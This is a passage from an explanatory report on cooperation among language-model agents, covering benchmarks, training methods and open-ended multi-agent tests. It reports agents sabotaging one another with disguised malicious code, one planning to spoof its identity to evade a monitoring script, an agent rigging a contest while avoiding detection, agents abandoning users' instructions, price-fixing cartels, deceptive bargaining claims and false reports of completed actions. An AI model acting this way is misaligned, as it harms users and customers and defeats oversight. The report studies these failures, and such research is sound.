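Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the scores may reflect "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and what to do about it. A contract states the new incentives outright, and a mediator reduces the final choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret past games, predict what they mean for the next one, and decide how to respond.

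Some evidence for this comes from the agents' written reasoning, which Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check for 15 kinds of justification. Self-interest was among the most common under every mechanism, so the agents generally saw cooperation as a way to earn more points. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism. They did not mention reciprocity. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, which removes the incentive to build a good reputation.

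However, agents that expressed uncertainty may not have misunderstood anything, since strangers are harder to predict than a regular partner. Agents almost never expressed confusion about the rules, although a confused model might not realise that it is confused. For mediators and contracts, the analysis covered only the final decision, so it would have missed any difficulty the agents had earlier, while designing and voting.

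Tewolde also suggests that the detailed records may have contained too much information. But in further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which varied the length of the records and the continuation probability, detailed records did better than simple ones in two of five settings. With both kinds of record, agents cooperated more when shown two past rounds instead of three, but they did not cooperate less when shown four instead of three. Agents also cooperated more under reputation when the continuation probability fell from 0.8 to 0.7, which should have weakened their reason to cooperate. This suggests that they were not weighing future rounds carefully, regardless of how clear the records were.

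Legibility alone also doesn't easily explain the stag hunt, where agents had the same kinds of record to interpret yet cooperated almost perfectly. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Legibility probably matters, but a mechanism's success also depends on whether it removes the obstacle to cooperation in a given game. A better test of legibility would keep the incentives fixed and change only how agents learn about them, for example by replacing a partner's full record with a label showing whether the partner is in good standing.

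### When users switch to models that earn more

The average scores weight each model equally, but in a real market users might abandon models that earn little. CoopEval approximates this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common.

Suppose that half of a population always cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2. At each step, CoopEval's version of the method multiplies a strategy's share by e raised to a tenth of its average payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Cooperators fall from 50% to 47.5% after one step and to less than 1% after 50. The population's average payoff drops from 1.5 points to just over 1.

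Now suppose that pairs play repeatedly with a continuation probability of 0.8, and that tit-for-tat players replace the unconditional cooperators. With equal shares, tit-for-tat players earn 1.4 points a round and constant defectors earn 1.2, so tit-for-tat takes over. If tit-for-tat players start at only 20%, they earn 1.04 points a round and constant defectors earn 1.08, so defection takes over. Selection therefore favors cooperation only if more than 25% of agents already reciprocate, which matches the one in four chance that makes tit-for-tat worthwhile for a single player.

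Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated, disappeared. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. They give no score for reputation because partners change, which makes it hard to assign a payoff to each match-up. The rise under repetition is especially encouraging because repetition doesn't need a mediator or anyone to enforce payments.

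These gains came from a change in the mix of models, not from any agent learning to cooperate. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff in the original population but the second-lowest in the final one, presumably because it had done well at the expense of models that later became rare.

The results suggest that cooperation could survive in a real market even if users simply choose whichever of these models earns the most. But the simulation never introduces a new strategy, while developers in an open market can keep releasing new agents, including some built to exploit the existing ones. Nothing stops unconditional cooperators from gradually entering a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, because both earn the same until a defector arrives. Users also choose models for price, speed and performance on other tasks, and may never learn how much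 another model would have earned them.

### Untested versions and mechanism cards

CoopEval ranks two versions of reputation and one version of each other mechanism, and Tewolde says that other versions could change the order. Mediation and contracts may have succeeded partly because of the voting procedure. Reputation may have done worse because agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records.

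The benchmark also leaves out many of the risks of these mechanisms. Its mediators always follow their published rules, and its software always collects the payments. None of the six models was told to deceive or exploit its partners. Each game is a small table of points that all players know, whereas agents in a market would often have to work out what a deal is worth to themselves and to others.

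Tewolde proposes that designers document such details in "mechanism cards", similar to the model cards that AI companies publish. A card would describe the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its theoretical guarantees, the version researchers tested, how well it performed, and any safety failures they saw. Designers might write on a card for CoopEval's contracts that someone must observe every action and collect every payment, and that two of the six models often failed to coordinate in a stag hunt even with contracts.

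### Cooperating with similar agents

CoopEval did not include similarity signals, which tell an agent how similar its partner's decision-making is to its own. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested these signals on nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, mostly in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each agent that the other's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, and that the other had received the same information.

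A score of 60% could mean that the partner has a 60% chance of making the same decision as the agent and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points and defecting is worth 1, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's should cooperate. On this interpretation, the threshold for cooperating is 50%. It was 75% in the earlier example of a near-copy because a partner that failed to match did the opposite, which gave a defector some chance of exploiting a cooperator.

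When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. The researchers also raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and for defecting alone to 6, which lowers the threshold to 20%. The models that responded to the similarity score then began cooperating at lower scores, as the calculation predicts.

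Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its stated reason was that defection was dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, where its stated reason was that both agents would see that defection was dominant. The wording of the prompt also affected the results: when it gave the same information as a percentage difference, Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0%, and Claude always defected.

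Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, expert-level exam questions and behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. In two control conditions, the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to the agents, so it contained no information about how either agent would behave. Gemini and Claude responded to these arbitrary scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma treated them as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini ignored every score.

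The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four sets of test questions. On the expert-level exam, the models' answers differed so much that agents shown the scores almost always defected. But when models judged their similarity from each other's answers and explanations, they rated themselves as highly similar even on this exam, and then cooperated much more. They may have given more weight to similar-sounding explanations than to differences in the answers.

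With similarity scores that the researchers calculated from the moral and personality questions, agents achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the same game, CoopEval's agents scored 0.77 with repetition, 0.83 with mediation and 0.84 with contracts, so the result with similarity scores would rank below all three. Kundu and colleagues say it would rank second in CoopEval, just above mediation, but they compare it with mediation's average over four games, which is 0.695. Both comparisons are rough because the two studies used different models.

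Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use false similarity scores to manipulate agents. If a defector convinced a partner like Gemini that they were 90% similar, the defector would probably get 3 points and the partner 0.

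## Training agents to cooperate

CoopEval's simulated market made low-earning models rarer but didn't change how any model behaved, which training can do. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat moves that earned more than usual. Developers already use this method to improve language models at tasks they do alone. But when two agents play a social dilemma and each learns only from its own reward, they usually end up defecting.

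### Why independent learners defect

Suppose that Row cooperates with probability *x* and Column with probability *y* in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Row's expected payoff is then

*V*₁ = 1 − *x* + 2*y*.

Row's gradient, the rate at which its payoff changes as *x* rises, is −1 whatever Column does, and Column's gradient with respect to *y* is also −1. If both start with a 50% probability of cooperating and change it by a tenth of their gradient at each step, neither cooperates after five steps, and each player's payoff has fallen from 1.5 points to 1. At each step, Row gains 0.1 points from its own change and loses 0.2 from Column's. Row's gradient includes only the gain, because it is calculated with Column's behaviour held fixed.

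The same blind spot can undo cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose that δ is 0.8, so the players expect four rounds after the first. Column cooperates in each round with probability *y*. From the second round on, Row copies Column's last move with probability *r* and otherwise defects. Row gives up a point each time it copies a cooperative move, so its gradient with respect to *r* is −4*y*, and it learns to reciprocate less. Column's gradient with respect to *y* is 8*r* − 5, so Column learns to defect once *r* falls below 5/8.

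### Learning that shapes the other learner

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA that corrects this. A LOLA agent maximises the payoff it would get after its partner's next learning step, instead of its payoff against the partner's current behaviour. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine how the two agents behave, the first agent's update is approximately

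Δθ₁ = α [ ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ],

where α is the size of its own learning steps and η the assumed size of its partner's. The first term is ordinary independent learning. The second multiplies how much the partner's behaviour matters to the agent by how much the agent's behaviour changes what the partner learns.

In the one-shot dilemma, the second term is zero because Column's gradient is −1 whatever Row does. In the repeated example, suppose *r* and *y* are both 0.5 and η is 0.1. The first term is −2. Row's payoff increases with *y* at a rate of 10 − 4*r* = 8, and Column's gradient increases with *r* at a rate of 8, so the second term is 0.1 × 8 × 8 = 6.4. The total is positive, so Row learns to reciprocate more, whereas an independent learner would reciprocate less.

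Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 subtracted from the standard payoffs; the scores here have the 3 added back. Pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 points a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent averaged 1.72 and the independent learner 1.46. Each player did better using LOLA, whichever method its partner used. A more elaborate version that was built to anticipate a LOLA partner gained nothing by doing so.

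However, a LOLA agent needs to know its partner's parameters or estimate them from behaviour. In a game where agents collected coins and hurt each other by taking each other's colour, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time with full access and about 60% with estimates. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the other agent is an independent learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

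A cheaper successor comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which also proves that LOLA implicitly does much the same thing. It works with advantages, meaning how much better a move turns out for a player than that player's average result from the same position. An independent learner reinforces its move in round *t* according to its own advantage, *A*¹. Advantage Alignment uses

*A*¹ₜ + βγ *A*²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*¹ₖ,

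where *A*² is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ makes older rounds count for less. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing lately. Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's only earlier round went 1 point better than average, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.62, so training reinforces cooperation. If that round went 1 point worse, the total is −2.62, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to withhold cooperation when they have not.

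### Caring about the partner's reward

A developer can also change what the agent is rewarded for. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, rewarded agents with a weighted average of the two players' payoffs, with weight *w* on the partner's and 1 − *w* on their own. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, a selfish agent should hunt stag only if the probability that its partner will do so is above 2/3. Prosocial rewards lower this threshold to 2/3 − *w*. The threshold is 1/6 for an agent that weights both payoffs equally, and an agent with *w* above 2/3 should hunt stag whatever its partner is likely to do.

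A single prosocial agent can be enough to produce cooperation. Once it hunts stag reliably, a selfish partner that learns from experience will learn that hunting stag earns more points and start doing so too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that this works in any two-player stag hunt if either player gives enough weight to the other's points, and in their simulations one prosocial player did almost as well as two. A developer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's points, may therefore gain by rewarding it for its partner's points too.

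Coordination was harder in larger groups. Making one agent prosocial helped a great deal when the other four played only with that agent, but it had little effect when all five played with one another. In a five-player weakest-link game, coordination remained poor even when every agent was prosocial.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that puts enough weight on its partner's payoff learns to cooperate, but a selfish partner still learns to defect and exploits it. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk and recommend conditional cooperation for such games.

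### Training against varied partners

Reciprocity can also emerge without any special update rule or change in rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It had to infer which kind of partner it was facing from that partner's moves. The networks learned to cooperate with one another, even though a standard algorithm trained each one to maximise only its own reward.

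The researchers then studied the steps of this process separately. A network that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. This made it vulnerable to extortion. A second network, trained against the first, learned to reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extorting networks trained together, they pushed each other into becoming more cooperative.

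Networks that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection. Networks that could see from the start who they were playing also ended in mutual defection, probably because they no longer had to adapt during the game and so gave their partners nothing to influence. The result is promising for language models, which also adapt to what they read, but Weis and colleagues did not test any.

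### Language models learn to be greedy

Language models start with habits from human text and earlier training, but Piche and colleagues found that these habits did not stop them from learning to defect like simpler learners. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own scores against copies of themselves. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions labelled A and B, all the models' scores started above the payoff from mutual defection and fell to it during training.

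The same happened in two bargaining games. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If the player with the winning hand gets all ten, the pair earns 100 points, or 50 each on average over many rounds. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. After training, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

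Advantage Alignment prevented this in most runs of Qwen-2.5-7B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation scored 3 and mutual defection 1, agents averaged 2.96 with the method's extra term and 1.0 without it. Both groups trained partly against older versions of themselves, so that variety alone did not produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues' random strategies were presumably more useful because some of them rewarded cooperation, while a greedy agent's earlier versions may all be greedy too.

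### Do the lessons carry over?

Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so their results don't show whether an agent that learns reciprocity in one game would use it in another. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested this with Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. They trained several versions of it on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a different reward. One version's reward was its own points, and another's was the pair's total. A third lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and received no other reward for its choice of move.

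The version rewarded with its own points learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. A far-sighted player would have cooperated, because mutual cooperation yields 3 points a round in this game and mutual defection only 1. The training therefore seems to have given the agent little credit for the effect of its moves on later rounds. The other two versions, which received moral rewards, learned to cooperate. Switching from the selfish reward to one of these moral rewards halfway through training partly reversed the selfish strategy.

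The researchers then tried the agents on four new games with new action labels, against a partner that moved at random. The agent with the penalty still almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected. The agent that had received the pair's total cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the total was highest if both defected. It had apparently learned to pick the cooperative action rather than work out what would benefit the pair.

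Even this success may be narrower than it looks. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the lesson generalised. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original two labels, the agents' behaviour changed, which suggests that the agents had partly learned which word to say. Models without this training can depend on labels too. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma whose actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even when the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, the models' choices became an erratic mix of the two.

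Developers can also train agents without trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. The training examples came from a single game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn, so transferring the behavior to other games is again the difficult part.

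### Partners without the training

Even if a developer produces an agent whose goodwill carries over to new games, its partners may come from developers who never tried to do this, or who trained their agents only to win. On Affonso's trust scale, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66, so an agent that expects every partner to be as cooperative as it is will sometimes be badly wrong.

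Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split show the losses this can cause. The table gives the row agent's average points per round after three kinds of training.

| | Partner trained on the pair's total | Partner trained on its own score | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the pair's total** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Trained on its own score** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
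| **Trained with Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

If developers could choose only between the first two kinds, they would face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Training an agent on its own score earns more with either kind of partner (50.6 rather than 49.9 with one, and 27.5 rather than 17.5 with the other), yet both developers do worse if both choose it. If they choose between training on the agent's own score and Advantage Alignment, they face a stag hunt. Advantage Alignment is then the better choice if there is more than about a 10% chance that the partner also uses it, because it gains 11.6 points a round with such a partner and loses only 1.3 with a greedy one. Conditional cooperation therefore answers much of the objection, though it still needs some partners who will reciprocate.

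A partner trained specifically to exploit an agent is a harder test. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win more than its share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. GPT-5 Nano accepted the same false claim in a single run. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no way to gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

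This is good evidence that reciprocity resists a learning exploiter, but not a guarantee. A perfect exploiter would still claim every coin in the tenth and last round, so the learner probably missed some opportunities. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when the researchers tried the method on another model, Olmo 3, with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The method also requires access to the other agent's rewards during training, which a developer can arrange when it trains both agents but not when the other agent belongs to a competitor.

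Agents that learn to influence their partners may still exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 points to their 103 in the second bargaining game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents to steer partners that were still learning. The trained agents led their partners to mutually beneficial outcomes in a stag hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, but to outcomes that favoured themselves in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken.

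## Truces, broken agreements and collusion in open-ended tests

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the game and told the agents what each outcome was worth. Deployed agents have to find out for themselves who else is involved, what the others want, and whether they can gain anything by cooperating.

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith et al., 2025), partly tested this. Concordia is a text simulator in which agents say in ordinary language what they do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Scenarios ranged from negotiation to collective action, and agents did well if they found opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. Smith and colleagues concluded that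 agents were still far from cooperating reliably, particularly where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm, neither of which an agent has to do when it only picks between two labelled actions.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test without scores. Three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite a Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the four-hour test 120 times for each model.

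All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

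Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that every agent accepted; and no settlement. Truces ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

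The 98% describes only how the runs ended. Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating, and in some runs the winner gave back what it had taken by force. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

Agents made truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in text files and in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program.

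The conflict resembled Chicken rather than a stag hunt, because only one language could win and a prolonged fight was worse for every agent than giving way. The agents made the conflict worse by misjudging one another's motives, a mistake that talk can correct. Removing the malicious code went beyond cheap talk, because the other agents could presumably check that the attacks had stopped.

The agents came into conflict even though they were copies of one model, because they all made the same hostile inference. Other tests by Anthropic went wrong in a similar way. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the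 same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to choose the language. They rewrote the program in each language, compared performance, and agreed to keep the fastest version. In one run, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught cherry-picking metrics. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. Nothing bound them to accept the result, and a selfish player in a one-off contest would have had little reason to, but they kept their word.

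### A price agreement that lasted until the next sale

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a contest in which each agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine near its rivals' for a simulated year. In July 2026, the contestants were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were. They could complain to a simulated management, which accepted the complaints but never acted on them.

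GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement, and asked them to fine or disqualify it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. The model tried to divide the market by product type and offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It also planned to break some of its promises by undercutting rivals on the most profitable items. Inc. Russia and Dagens report that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

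Opus 5 broke agreements more often but did not win. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Dagens reports that Opus 5 won with $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine with no competitors.

These numbers are more like anecdotes than measurements. The researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the test was too limited to rank them by reliability. The benchmark instructed earlier models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, which invites ruthless play. But price-fixing also occurred outside this round. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an earlier Claude model was the only one of three contestants to initiate price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

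### What the agreement lacked

In the theory of repeated games, an agreement may break down because nothing enforces it, the game ends too soon, or the players have no reputation to lose. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day and customers buy from the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20, which is $12.70 more on the first day.

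Nothing enforced the promise. A contract that fined a seller more than $12.70 for undercutting would have removed the gain, but management never imposed a fine. The promise was cheap talk in Aumann's sense, because a seller that intends to charge $2.14 also has reason to ask the others to charge $2.15.

The contest was, however, long enough for the threat of retaliation to make cheating unprofitable. If the other two sellers had responded by selling at cost for good, the cheater would have earned $19.20 once and then nothing. Keeping the agreement would have earned more as long as the continuation probability was above about 0.66, and for most of a year of daily sales, the sellers had far more future sales ahead of them than that threshold requires. The contest had a known end, but GPT-5.6 Sol cut its price straight after the deal, so the approaching end is a poor explanation for that breach.

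Cheating was profitable because the response was mild. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, it recovered its own sales but hardly punished GPT-5.6 Sol. With all three sellers at $2.14, each earns $6.40 a day, 10 cents less than under the agreement. At that rate, the cheater would take 127 days to lose what it gained on the first day. A threat to sell at cost would have been a better deterrent, but a seller that carries it out also gives up its own profits.

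Agents could build reputations within a game, because they faced the same rivals all year and could remember who had cheated. Those reputations could not carry over to the next game, and pseudonyms kept rivals from using what they might have known about a model. If the count of 11 covers all six games, Opus 5 broke about two agreements per game, which suggests that rivals kept making deals with it after the first breach.

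A record helps only if agents draw the right conclusions from it. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but the listener wasn't warned that any scout might lie. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Anthropic notes that agents now enter markets without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to.

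### Promises that fail without a motive

The theory treats breaking a promise as a choice. Two studies from October 2026 examine promises that agents break for other reasons, though the promises in both studies were made to people.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow". The researchers sent 293 requests of this sort to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They counted three kinds of failure: promising something impossible, claiming to have done something the model had not done, and promising something possible without using the tool that would make it happen.

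When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed in one of these ways. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, but it also judged all the replies, including its own. Telling the open models how they ran cut failures nearly in half when they had no way to act. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because there they failed by making promises and then not calling the tool. Firmer instructions removed most failures but made the models refuse more requests they could have met. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better and led to fewer such refusals.

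The other study, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tests when an agent drops a promise it could keep. In a simulated office chat, an assistant promised a colleague to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when an agenda was final. Someone later cancelled the promised task. Under the researchers' rule, only the person who received the promise can release the agent from it, unless that person or the employer's policy has authorised someone else, so a manager can't do so on rank alone.

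An agent can therefore go wrong by obeying a person who has no right to cancel a promise, or by carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation. The mistake a model made depended largely on its size. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the colleague it had made the promise to cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of those runs, and in every run when a manager gave the instruction.

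Qwen3.8-27B failed to carry out 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, and Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out 64%, partly because one type of request left out necessary information. When the right person had cancelled a promise and an uninvolved colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models did so in at least 67% of runs.

A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. It did much less to stop agents from carrying out cancelled promises, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna carried them out more often with the paragraph than without it. Having the agent keep a written list of its commitments and their status helped with this problem. With both the list and the paragraph, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose to 83%, from 49% with the paragraph alone.

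These failures matter for trust between agents because a partner sees only that the promise was not kept. A partner playing grim trigger will punish an agent as a cheat even if the agent never had the right tool or a third party talked it out of the deal. A rival could exploit this by telling a competitor's partner that the deal was off.

### When cooperation is collusion

If the agents running the vending machines had kept their agreement, they would have gained at their customers' expense. This kind of cooperation is collusion. A group of agents colludes when its members coordinate their actions, each does better than it would by acting separately, and someone outside the group loses as a result.

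To test the definition on the price agreement, suppose that 30 customers a day would pay up to $2.50 for a bottle and 10 more would pay up to $2. Suppose also that without an agreement, competition would push the price down to $1.60, 10 cents above cost. A customer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price they do pay.

| Per day | No agreement, $1.60 | Agreement kept, $2.15 |
|---|---|---|
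| Bottles sold | 40 | 30 |
| Profit of the three sellers | $4.00 | $19.50 |
| Customers' gain | $31.00 | $10.50 |
| Total | $35.00 | $30.00 |

The agreement meets the definition because the sellers coordinate to earn $6.50 each instead of about $1.33, while customers together lose $20.50. The combined total for sellers and customers also falls, because ten people go without a drink that they valued at more than it cost. This makes the harm worse, but the definition does not require it. If every customer would have paid $2.50, the agreement would still have been collusion, even though it would only have moved money from customers to sellers. Sharing a delivery van to save money would not have been collusion, because nobody outside the group would have lost.

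Breaking the agreement did not help the customers much either. With all three machines at $2.14, the 30 buyers save a total of 30 cents a day and still pay 54 cents more per bottle than they would under competition. The number of broken agreements is therefore a bad measure of whether a cartel failed, though it is a better measure of how the sellers treated one another.

Agents can collude without talking to each other. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale price of 10, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since full competition produces them too. Stronger signs are a shared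 price that stays well above cost and a seller that doesn't undercut the others when it could profit by doing so.

Whether an agreement harms anyone "compared with acting separately" depends on what the agents would otherwise have done. In the programming tournament, two users lost the version they had asked for. If the alternative was three agents each following their instructions and wrecking one another's work, the tournament arguably harmed nobody, because at least one version of the program survived. But if the agents would otherwise have stopped and asked a human, the tournament deprived the users of a say in the decision. It is hard to call this collusion, because the losing agents did not gain in any obvious sense, but it has the same worrying feature of agents making a deal without consulting people who have a stake in it.

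Cooperation between agents can also harm the people running them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented agents in 2026 that helped one another in ways their operators had not wanted, some to the detriment of their own tasks, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026).

### Tools that work for cartels too

Every mechanism that helps two players out of a Prisoner's Dilemma could also help these sellers, because undercutting is their form of defection. Talking lets them agree on a price. Repeated interaction makes undercutting costly, and public prices give each seller a record of who undercut. They could build trust in small steps, raising prices by 5 cents a week as long as everyone follows, so that no seller risks much by going first. An enforced contract would hold the price even among sellers who distrust one another. Rewarding each seller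 for the others' profits would remove much of the temptation to undercut.

Each of these mechanisms could support a cartel just as it could a climate agreement, because it works on the players' payoffs and a cartel's customers are not players. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it will be difficult to balance achieving cooperation with avoiding both collusion and conflict, and groups of agents often lack safety properties that each member has on its own.

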